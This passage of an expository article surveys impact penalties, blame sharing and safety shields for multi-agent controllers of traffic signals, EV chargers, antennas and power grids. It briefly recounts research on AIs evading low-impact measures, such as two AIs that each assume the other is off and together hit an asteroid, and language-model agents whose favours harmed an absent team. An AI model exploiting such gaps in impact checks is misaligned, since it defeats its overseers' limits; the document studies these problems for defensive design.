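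Traffic signals routinely make this kind of repair. A signal may hold back a side street for 20 seconds while a group of cars passes, then give the side street a longer green. If the penalty is calculated as though the light will stay red, the controller is penalised for a queue it was about to clear. Lindner and colleagues recommend predicting future effects under a more realistic policy, such as the agent's own.

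The measure must also ignore trivial differences. If a green light lasts one second longer, different cars reach the next junction together, and soon almost every car in the city is somewhere other than where it would have been. A penalty based on the positions of individual cars would therefore be large for nearly every action, and the agent would learn to do as little as possible. Average queue lengths are a better measure, although they can hide a long wait on a small street.

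### Whose returns count, and who knows them?

The method in *Be Considerate* requires an estimate of what others can expect. For infrastructure, a neighbour's local metric could provide a first estimate, but it may leave out the people who suffer most. For example, a cell's average data rate does not show that calls drop at its edge. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate can lead an agent to ignore people's needs or actively harm them. Agents may also measure their rewards on different scales, such as megabits and minutes of waiting, and no formula determines how to weigh one against the other.

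The operator also has to decide how to combine the estimates. In one test, six agents took turns playing with a doll, and the acting agent had to choose where to leave it. When it maximised the agents' average prospects, it left the doll near the majority. When it maximised the prospects of the worst-off agent, it chose the place that was best for whoever was farthest away. When it avoided making anyone worse off, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have harmed one agent.

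The experiments assume that the other agents follow fixed policies and begin only after the acting agent has finished, whereas infrastructure controllers run continuously and at the same time. Drivers also change their routes in response to a traffic signal, so an estimate of a street's future delay can be wrong as soon as the controller acts on it.

### Tests since 2025

Tests of these impact penalties in simulators of mobile networks, power grids, roads or clouds are hard to find. The closest recent work is *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026), which rewards self-driving cars according to their effect on everyone's travel time. The method calculates this effect by simulating alternatives to a car's chosen route. To save computing time, the paper proposes doing so only for the cars whose past routes changed total travel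 time the most. This method resembles a difference reward more than an impact penalty, because its objective already specifies total travel time as the quantity to protect.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that did favours for one another in shared software. Some favours could harm an absent team. The penalty reduced the share of these favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also agreed to only 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. Automatic reports on which code had broken a test helped agents keep doing favours in safer ways. In shared infrastructure, operators could likewise tell a controller which of its actions had caused problems in neighbouring systems.

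Weighting the penalty too heavily can stop useful work entirely. In experiments in *RLVP* (2026), agents that received a penalty but no reward for results ended every run with zero successes. *RLVP* recommends penalising what an agent does, never what it fails to do. That advice doesn't carry over well to traffic signals, because a signal can block a street by not changing.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that avoiding side effects can work in controlled settings but is much harder in open social ones. Infrastructure lies somewhere in between, because its physics is fairly well known but the people who use it keep adapting.

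### When no single charger has an impact

The transformer in the car-charging example has 215 kW to spare at night, enough for thirty 7 kW chargers. A thirty-first overloads it by 2 kW, and each further charger adds 7 kW, so forty chargers overload it by 65 kW. The table shows how much of this overload each charger would count as its own impact under different assumptions.

| What each charger assumes | Overload it expects to cause | Sum for forty chargers |
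|---|---|---|
| All the others stay off | 0 | 0 |
| Only those that started earlier are on | 0 for the first thirty, 2 kW for the next, 7 kW for each of the last nine | 65 kW |
| All the others are on | 7 kW | 280 kW |

If all forty decide at once and each assumes that the others stay off, none expects a penalty and the transformer is overloaded by 65 kW. If they decide one after another, the penalties add up to the right total, but they all fall on the last ten, even though these charge in the same way as the first thirty.

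Assuming that all the other chargers are on causes the opposite mistake. A penalty large enough to stop one charger then stops all forty, and the 215 kW go unused. If each controller instead predicts that the other chargers will do what they did the night before, all forty charge on the first night, none on the second and all forty again on the third.

A penalty on load instead of overload does not depend on what other chargers do, since every charger adds 7 kW. But it penalises the first charger, which is harmless, as much as the thirty-first, which causes the overload. Suppose a night's charging is worth £7 to each household. A weight above £1 per kilowatt then stops every car and a weight below £1 stops none, so no weight leads to thirty cars charging.

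*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes a more general version of this difficulty. Engineers might start with a weight on the penalty so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. But a single reduction could take the AI straight from doing nothing to behaving dangerously, because the range of weights at which it is both useful and safe may be very narrow or may not exist.

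Armstrong and Levinstein also recognised that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. Their method compares the world with and without the AI on a huge number of variables. One variable they suggest is the electricity use of an entire county, provided the AI's own use is too small to detect against normal variation. Each of thousands of car chargers would pass such a test on its own, even if they all started at the same time.

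"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" describes a deliberate use of this effect, in which two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one. Each assumes the other is off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own impact to be small. With both coordinates, the laser hits the asteroid. The chargers overload the transformer in the same way, but nobody intends that result.

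Armstrong and Levinstein suggest preventing unwanted joint effects by making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. This may stop AIs from deliberately relying on one another, but it would not prevent the overload, because chargers cause it by ignoring one another. Armstrong and Levinstein call the idea a patch for one particular issue, not a proof that there are no others.

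### Penalties on joint impact

An operator can measure the overload from all the chargers together and then divide the penalty among them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls for ways to share blame among AI systems that act jointly. Switching off one of forty chargers still leaves an overload of 58 kW, so a test of whether any single charger could have prevented the overload would blame none of them. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) therefore first defines the blame of the group, which could have avoided the outcome by coordinating, and then divides it among the members.

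*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) turns this idea into a working method for robots that do harm only in combination. For example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves can block a corridor that people need. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty of all the plans, divides it among the robots, and has some of them plan again. The robots still put their tasks first, so some harm remains when avoiding it would make them do their tasks worse.

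The monitor bases each robot's share on how much that robot could have reduced the penalty. Leaving out a tiny constant, it gives each robot a score of

½ × (highest possible penalty + reduction the robot could have achieved)

and divides the actual penalty in proportion to the scores. Suppose the penalty is 10, which is also the highest possible, and one robot could have reduced it by 8 and another by 2. Their scores are 9 and 6, so they receive penalties of 6 and 4. A robot that could have done nothing would still score 5 and receive part of the blame.

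In simulations of a warehouse, a kitchen and underwater sampling, this method reduced joint harm more than difference rewards or an adapted version of *Be Considerate* did. The researchers also tested two real robots on a map where some harm was unavoidable. The table shows the average share of states with a side effect.

| Method | States with a side effect |
|---|---|
| No mitigation | 40.33% |
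| Difference reward | 38.86% |
| Adapted *Be Considerate* | 46.83% |
| Blame assignment, extended to unfamiliar situations | 10.33% |

The adapted *Be Considerate* method did worse than no mitigation because the joint penalty was small with only two robots, and each robot was less cautious. A test with two robots on a single map is limited evidence, but it shows that a method designed for one agent can fail when several act together.

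The method gives each of forty identical chargers a penalty of 65 ÷ 40, or about 1.6 kW. Since the penalties are equal, chargers that respond in the same way would all move to another time and create a new peak there. Rustagi and Saisubramanian's main comparison avoids this problem because only half of the robots replan. Moving twenty of the chargers to the second half of the night would prevent the overload, but all forty have equal blame, so the monitor would have to choose the twenty at random.

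It is unclear how well these results carry over to infrastructure. In the experiments, each additional robot adds less harm than the one before, whereas the first thirty chargers do no harm and the later ones do a lot. The method also assumes that one robot's actions do not affect another's progress. This holds for chargers as long as the transformer keeps working, but not for junctions, where cars released by one signal join the queue at the next. Planning for 100 simulated robots took between 4 minutes and nearly 3.5 hours, which may be acceptable for a night's charging but is far too slow for a traffic signal.

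*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) also adjusts each agent's penalty according to its responsibility, and reports that small, local penalties can limit joint harm. It compares these penalties to the score-based bonuses described in the previous section, which leave equilibria unchanged. The penalties therefore have to do more than the bonuses to move controllers out of a harmful equilibrium.

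A monitor for joint impact also needs to know every controller's plans. The operator of a single transformer could collect these more easily than a monitor of data centres with different owners could.

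## How much of the network should a safety shield cover?

A controller subject to charges or impact penalties may still cause harm if the reward is high enough. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) reports an example from a simulation of ten cars driving in a line. Nine of the cars had learned controllers, which had to follow the car in front as closely as possible without crashing. One set of controllers lost 1,600 points for every step in an unsafe state, but still broke the safety condition in a significant share of runs. The best of them drove very close together despite the risk of a crash.

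A safety shield blocks unsafe actions instead of penalising them. Cars with shields had no observed violations, but they kept larger gaps. Their best score was 26,435, compared with 16,854 for the best cars without shields (lower is better).

### What a shield guarantees

A shield needs a safety condition, a model that predicts what each action could lead to, and a replacement for the actions it rejects. The model has to look well ahead. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 100 metres to stop. If a stationary car is 60 metres in front, they haven't collided yet, but no action can prevent a crash, so the shield has to make the car brake before the gap falls below 100 metres.

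To find the states from which a shield can guarantee safety, engineers start with all the states that satisfy the safety condition. They remove each state from which no action is certain to keep the system inside the set, and repeat this until no such states remain. From any remaining state, the shield permits only actions that keep the system inside the set, whatever else happens in the model. A system that starts inside the set therefore stays there, whichever permitted actions the controller chooses. The same shield therefore works for a learned controller, an optimising one or a fixed rule, during training and in operation.

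The guarantee covers only what the condition and the model include. Suppose each car charger on a street has a shield that protects the fuse of its own house. If forty chargers start together, all forty shields allow it because 7 kW is safe for each fuse, but the combined load overloads the transformer they share.

### A shield for one antenna at a time

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) describes a shield for learned tilt controllers, built at Ericsson and tested on a simulated network of 21 cells. It defines safety as doing at least as well as a method that operators already accept, such as a rule written by experts. The learned controller and the accepted method each propose tilting the antenna up one degree, tilting it down one degree or leaving it unchanged. A neural network predicts the result of each proposal,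 and the shield carries out the one with the best predicted result.

The prediction uses one cell's current coverage, capacity and quality, plus the proposed change, to estimate the same three measures after the change. Each measures a risk, so lower is better. Only quality reflects interference with neighbouring cells. The inputs do not include the neighbours' upcoming changes, although the same learned policy is choosing a tilt for each of them at the same time.

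Suppose the shield scores proposals by adding the squares of the risks, as the controller's reward does, and capacity stays the same. Two neighbouring cells are in the same condition, and both controllers propose to point their beams higher. The table shows the result for either cell.

| Beams pointed higher | Coverage risk | Quality risk | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cell | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |
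| This cell only | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Both cells | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

Each shield predicts 0.25 and approves the move, but both cells end up at 0.45, which is worse than leaving the beams unchanged. Even when only one cell moves, the shield allows more interference in exchange for better coverage of its own cell. It would not detect a drop in the neighbour's coverage or capacity. Since the shield uses the existing method as its baseline, it also allows any harm to neighbours that this method already causes.

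The prediction reflects the neighbours' average behaviour because the neural network learned from data that included them. The researchers generated that data by randomly varying the simulator's settings, and a version trained on records from a real network did about as well. But cells that share a policy and face similar conditions probably adjust in the same direction more often than cells in the random data do.

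In the tests, a learned controller without a shield at first performed far worse than the existing method. With the shield, it stayed close to that method from the start and slightly outperformed it early on. The shield's protection was clearer for coverage than for quality. Tilt did not affect capacity in any experiment, so only coverage and quality are useful for the comparison.

Aumayr and colleagues also tried a simpler version that makes no predictions and picks at random between the existing method and the learned controller. It picks the existing method less often as rewards improve. This limits how often an untrained controller acts, but it doesn't check individual actions. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same standard but trains its improved policy on records of the existing method.

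Ericsson demonstrated a different kind of tilt shield in 2021. The operator writes a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "coverage always stays above this level". The software builds a simplified model of the network from what the controller has learned and checks which actions could break the rule. The rule sets an absolute limit instead of a comparison with an older method, and it could include the neighbouring cell's signal quality. The guarantee would still depend on whether the simplified model includes what the neighbour's controller might do.

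### One shield for everything, or one for each region

Researchers have since extended logic-based shields to several controllers at once, though mostly in simulated warehouses, railways and lines of cars. Designers can shield a group of controllers in three main ways.

| Design | When it is sound | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| One central shield | The model includes every part and every possible outcome, and the shield can check all actions together | Grows exponentially with the number of variables |
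| Regional shields | Each danger falls within one region, or the shields agree on what may cross the border | Depends on how many controllers interact in a region |
| Local shields with contracts | Every shield keeps its promise as long as the others keep theirs, and the promises together ensure the network's safety | Low for each shield, plus the work of finding suitable promises |

A central shield permits the most actions, because it can approve an action in one place based on what will happen elsewhere. But it must account for every combination of the controllers' states. If each controller has 100 possible states, two have 10,000 combinations and ten have 10²⁰. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. When they reduced the largest permitted gap between cars from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took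 78 minutes to compute, while separate local shields for the same task took 3 seconds.

A central shield also needs constant communication with every controller and, like any central control, may be unacceptable to competing owners.

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) used regional shields for simulated robots with learned controllers. Each shield watches one part of the map, and a robot passes from one shield to the next when it crosses a border. The robots had no collisions in any of the four grid-world tests and did about as well as with a central shield. Regional shields also worked with four robots in tests that were too large for a central one. In one of these, robots without shields earned more reward but collided more often.

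Brorholt and colleagues object that regional shields save little computing when many agents interact in the same place. Another design merges the shields of agents that come close to each other, but it checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it can allow an action that makes a later collision unavoidable.

Although junctions and antennas stay in one region, their effects reach others. Suppose a road between two regions has room for 20 more cars, and each region has its own shield. If each shield approves a green light that sends 12 cars onto the road, 24 cars will arrive. The shields can avoid this if each may approve at most ten cars, or if only one is responsible for the road.

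How much of the network a shield must cover depends on the safety condition. For a transformer's limit, one shield covering the homes connected to it is enough. For a road's capacity, the shield must cover the junctions at both ends. For a frequency limit, it must cover every site on the connected grid.

### Shields that rely on one another's promises

Local shields are often impossible without some agreement between controllers. In the line of cars, a controller can keep its distance from the car in front, but it can't stop the car behind from hitting it. After a crash, both cars stop where they are, and the controller can no longer guarantee any distance. So if the controller is required never to crash, no action is safe enough, even on an empty road.

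Brorholt and colleagues solve this with a contract between the cars. The rear car's shield guarantees that it will never hit the car in front. The next car's shield relies on that guarantee and provides the same one for the car ahead, and so on up the line. Computing the shield for one car took 6.5 seconds, and the researchers copied it to the other eight. The cars don't need to communicate on the road, because each car's responsibility is fixed in advance.

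The same method was used for a simulated chemical plant with ten production units that pass material to one another. A unit near the end can't guarantee its customer a steady supply unless the units before it are guaranteed not to run empty. Each of the ten controllers has nine possible actions, so there are about 3.5 billion joint actions, far too many for a central shield. The local shields took less than a second to compute. Controllers trained with them had costs of 172, compared with 291 for the best controllers trained without shields.

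The proof requires the guarantees to have an order, so that each shield relies only on those before it. Otherwise the reasoning can be circular. Suppose two neighbouring shields each guarantee to respect a limit as long as the other does. If both exceed it at once, neither has violated its guarantee. An order is easy to find on a one-way main road, but around a city block every junction both sends traffic to the others and depends on them.

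*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) removes the need for an order by checking all the promises together. It proves that if every promise has held so far, no combination of permitted actions can break one at the next step. Since all the promises hold at the start, they hold from then on.

The paper's smallest example has two controllers that can each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1 at the same time. This is like two car chargers on a line that can supply only one car at a time. If each charger's shield must ensure safety whatever the other charger does, neither shield can ever permit charging, and the line stays unused. If the second charger's shield guarantees that it will stay off, the first can charge.

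The researchers' program searches for such promises, keeps the contracts it can prove safe, and lets the controllers learn which brings the most reward. In the largest of six simulated tasks, it examined up to 12,001 possible contracts and proved up to 390 of them safe. In three of the tasks, the chosen safety condition ruled out ordinary local shields. Where such shields were possible, contracts outperformed them and came close to the results of shielded controllers trained and run centrally.

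In one of these tasks, two doors stay open only while a helper stands on a plate. A third agent has to walk through them and must always be able to get back. Without a contract, its shield keeps it away from both doors because a helper might leave. The agent can go through if a contract keeps the helpers in place until it reaches its goal.

Such contracts have drawbacks for infrastructure. The best safe behaviour is possible only if one of the certified contracts permits it. The program also chooses which charger has to stay off based on total reward, not fairness. The proof covers a change of contract only when a simulation restarts. A power grid never restarts in this sense, so an operator would first have to show that the grid's state at the moment of the change is also safe under the new contract.

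### The cost of limits that are always safe

The transformer in the car-charging example has 215 kW to spare for 40 homes. If each home is limited to a fortieth of this, or about 5.4 kW, the cars can't overload the transformer, whatever the other homes do. But on a night when only 20 cars charge, they can use only 107.5 kW, and half the spare capacity goes unused.

This often costs the households nothing. A car that needs 21 kilowatt-hours is full after 3.9 hours instead of 3, still within the six cheap hours. But a car that needs 40 kilowatt-hours takes 7.4 hours, compared with 5.7 at its charger's full 7 kW. Its owner pays the daytime price for the rest, even if half the transformer's capacity went unused all night.

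Jalilian, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Dynamic Operating Envelopes for Network-Admissible Flexibility at the Grid Edge*, explain this loss geometrically. With two homes, we can draw every safe combination of demands on a graph. If only the sum matters, these combinations form a triangle. Independent limits form a rectangle, since each home may use its full allowance whatever the other does, and the rectangle has to fit inside the triangle. The largest one covers half of it. With *n* homes, the share is

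*n*! ÷ *n*ⁿ

which is 22% for three homes and less than 0.04% for ten. Most of the lost combinations are uneven ones, where a few homes use a lot and the others little.

Homes that coordinate can use some of these combinations. In simulations of European local networks, the researchers gave some customers a joint limit and the others separate ones. The total range of power that customers could safely draw or supply grew by about 25% when 30% of customers on a test network coordinated, and by about 43% when 20 customers on a larger network did.

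A limit is only safe if the operator has checked every combination of demands it allows. *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Operating Envelopes-enabled Demand Response Scheme* (2023) notes that limits calculated separately for each household don't guarantee that every combination is safe. Its remedy is to simulate the network with random demands inside the limits. But random tests can miss herding. If forty chargers each draw a random amount between 0 and 7 kW, their total averages 140 kW and almost never reaches 215 kW. On a night with a cheap tariff, all forty may draw 7 kW at once, for a total of 280 kW.

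### Limits that follow the state of the network

A network operator can waste less capacity by using dynamic operating envelopes, which are limits it recalculates as conditions change. If the operator knows that only 20 of the 40 cars will charge tonight, it can allow each of them 10.75 kW, more than their chargers can use.

Most of the field evidence concerns solar panels, which raise the network's voltage when they feed in too much power at once. SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) describes a trial by two Australian operators between 2021 and 2023. The operators' software calculated export limits and the customers' inverters followed them, without any learned controllers. In South Australia, the limit for each customer varied between 1.5 and 10 kW. On average, customers could export 10 kW or their system's full capacity 99.4% of the time, and voltages stayed within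 the permitted range more than 99.5% of the time.

In Victoria, the operator AusNet tested the idea with customers who would otherwise have been allowed to export little or nothing. Their export limit was below their inverter's capacity about 75% of the time. Only about 12% of the limits came directly from the calculated capacity of the local substation. Another third were intermediate steps, because the software raises a limit gradually and checks the voltage as it goes. The voltage at customers' connections never exceeded the legal maximum, which AusNet takes as a sign that its method could be less cautious.

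AusNet based its limits on averages of past behaviour, which it updated weekly. If households inside or outside the trial suddenly change their habits, the limits are out of date until the next update. De Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues (2026), in *Allocation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Radial Distribution Networks*, show in simulations that limits also differ significantly depending on whether the operator uses a simplified or a full model of power flow.

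The South Australian software gave equal limits to all participating customers on a transformer, so the limits worked like a shield for the whole transformer. A customer whose own voltage was normal could have to export less, and so lose income, to protect a neighbour.

During the trial, an incorrect weather reading once stopped the software that calculates the limits. It had issued limits an hour ahead, so about an hour later the sites fell back to a default of 1.5 kW. This default is cautious for the local network, but every site switches to it at the same moment. If 100,000 homes were each exporting 5 kW, the grid would suddenly lose 350 megawatts of supply. SA Power Networks has since planned for disconnected sites to wait four hours, rather than 30 minutes, before switching to the default.

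Limits on demand, which car charging would need, are less advanced. ARENA's *Jemena Dynamic Electric Vehicle Charging Trial* describes a trial that ended in 2023 and used dynamic limits for some of 176 electric cars in three parts of Australia. *The intersection of Dynamic Operating Envelopes and Vehicle-to-Grid Technology* (Fraser, Weise and colleagues, 2026) found that operators still had no agreed way to divide capacity among households that want to charge. Whether customers would accept such limits was largely untested. Flexible export limits usually let people sell more solar power, but charging limits offer them no such benefit.

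### When shields conflict

A shield that protects one site can endanger another. In July 2026, for example, some data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid to protect their computers. This raised the voltage, which made other data centres disconnect too.

Replacement actions can also clash. Suppose two neighbouring cells have shields that point the beam lower whenever interference is too high. If only one cell does this, interference falls and the other cell still covers the border between them, but if both do it at once, phones along the border may lose their signal.

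Two shields may leave a controller with no permitted action. Suppose a power plant fails, and a shield for the grid's frequency requires a home battery to supply at least 3 kW. The local voltage is already high, so a second shield permits at most 2 kW, and no setting satisfies both. If the software applies the shields one after the other, the second overrides the first, so the order in which they were installed determines whether frequency or voltage takes priority.

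Two upper limits don't have this problem, since staying under the lower one satisfies both. RenewEconomy, an Australian energy news site, describes a trial that combines the operator's export limit with a signal from the electricity retailer, which may want less solar power when prices are negative. The trial has 100 customers and runs until the end of 2026. More serious conflicts become possible once someone also requires a minimum.

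Adalat and colleagues found that a purely local shield can leave a robot with no permitted actions. In their warehouse task, a robot must not block another that is carrying a requested shelf. In some positions, the blocking robot has no move that is safe against everything the other might do. A contract solves this by limiting what the other robot may do.

Engineers can look for such cases before installation. Brorholt and colleagues combine shields only if they permit at least one common action in every state. But this check relies on the same model as the shields. If an event outside the model puts the system in a state the shields don't cover, there may be no safe action left, and the proof can't be used to identify the least harmful unsafe one.

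### Which condition should yield

When two conditions can't both hold, it makes sense to give up the one whose violation does less damage and is easier to reverse. In November 2022, South Australia lost its main connection to the neighbouring state and couldn't export its surplus solar power. To keep the state's grid stable, SA Power Networks raised the voltage at the national market operator's request so that some rooftop solar systems would reduce their output. This pushed the voltage at many homes above the normal limit, which had held almost without exception until then. On three days, the operator also set the flexible export limits to zero.

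Widening the shield's coverage should not always take priority, however. Fraser and colleagues modelled drivers who need their car urgently and press a "charge now" button. Limits strict enough to prevent new peaks could make the button useless when people most needed it. A fairly modest increase in the limits restored most of the button's effect.

In the transformer example, suppose all forty cars are charging at 5.4 kW and ten drivers press the button. Their chargers go up to 7 kW, which overloads the transformer by about 16 kW, or 5%. A short overload of that size only adds to the transformer's wear, but a parent who can't collect a sick child has no alternative. If all forty drivers press the button, the limit no longer protects the transformer, so the operator could allow up to ten cars to override it at a time.

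Fraser and colleagues point out that operators can't see how urgent a household's need is. Drivers might press the button every night unless there is a fee or a monthly limit of a few uses. A fee would keep exceptions rare, but it would disadvantage poorer households, as fees usually do.

The same reasoning supports ride-through rules for data centres, whose own protection should not disconnect them during a voltage dip unless the dip would damage their equipment. In that case disconnecting is reasonable, and the grid needs enough reserve to cope with the loss.

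Engineers have to build most of these priorities into the settings in advance. SA Power Networks' staff had days to adjust the export limits by hand during the 2022 outage, while a data centre's protection has to react to a voltage dip within a fraction of a second.
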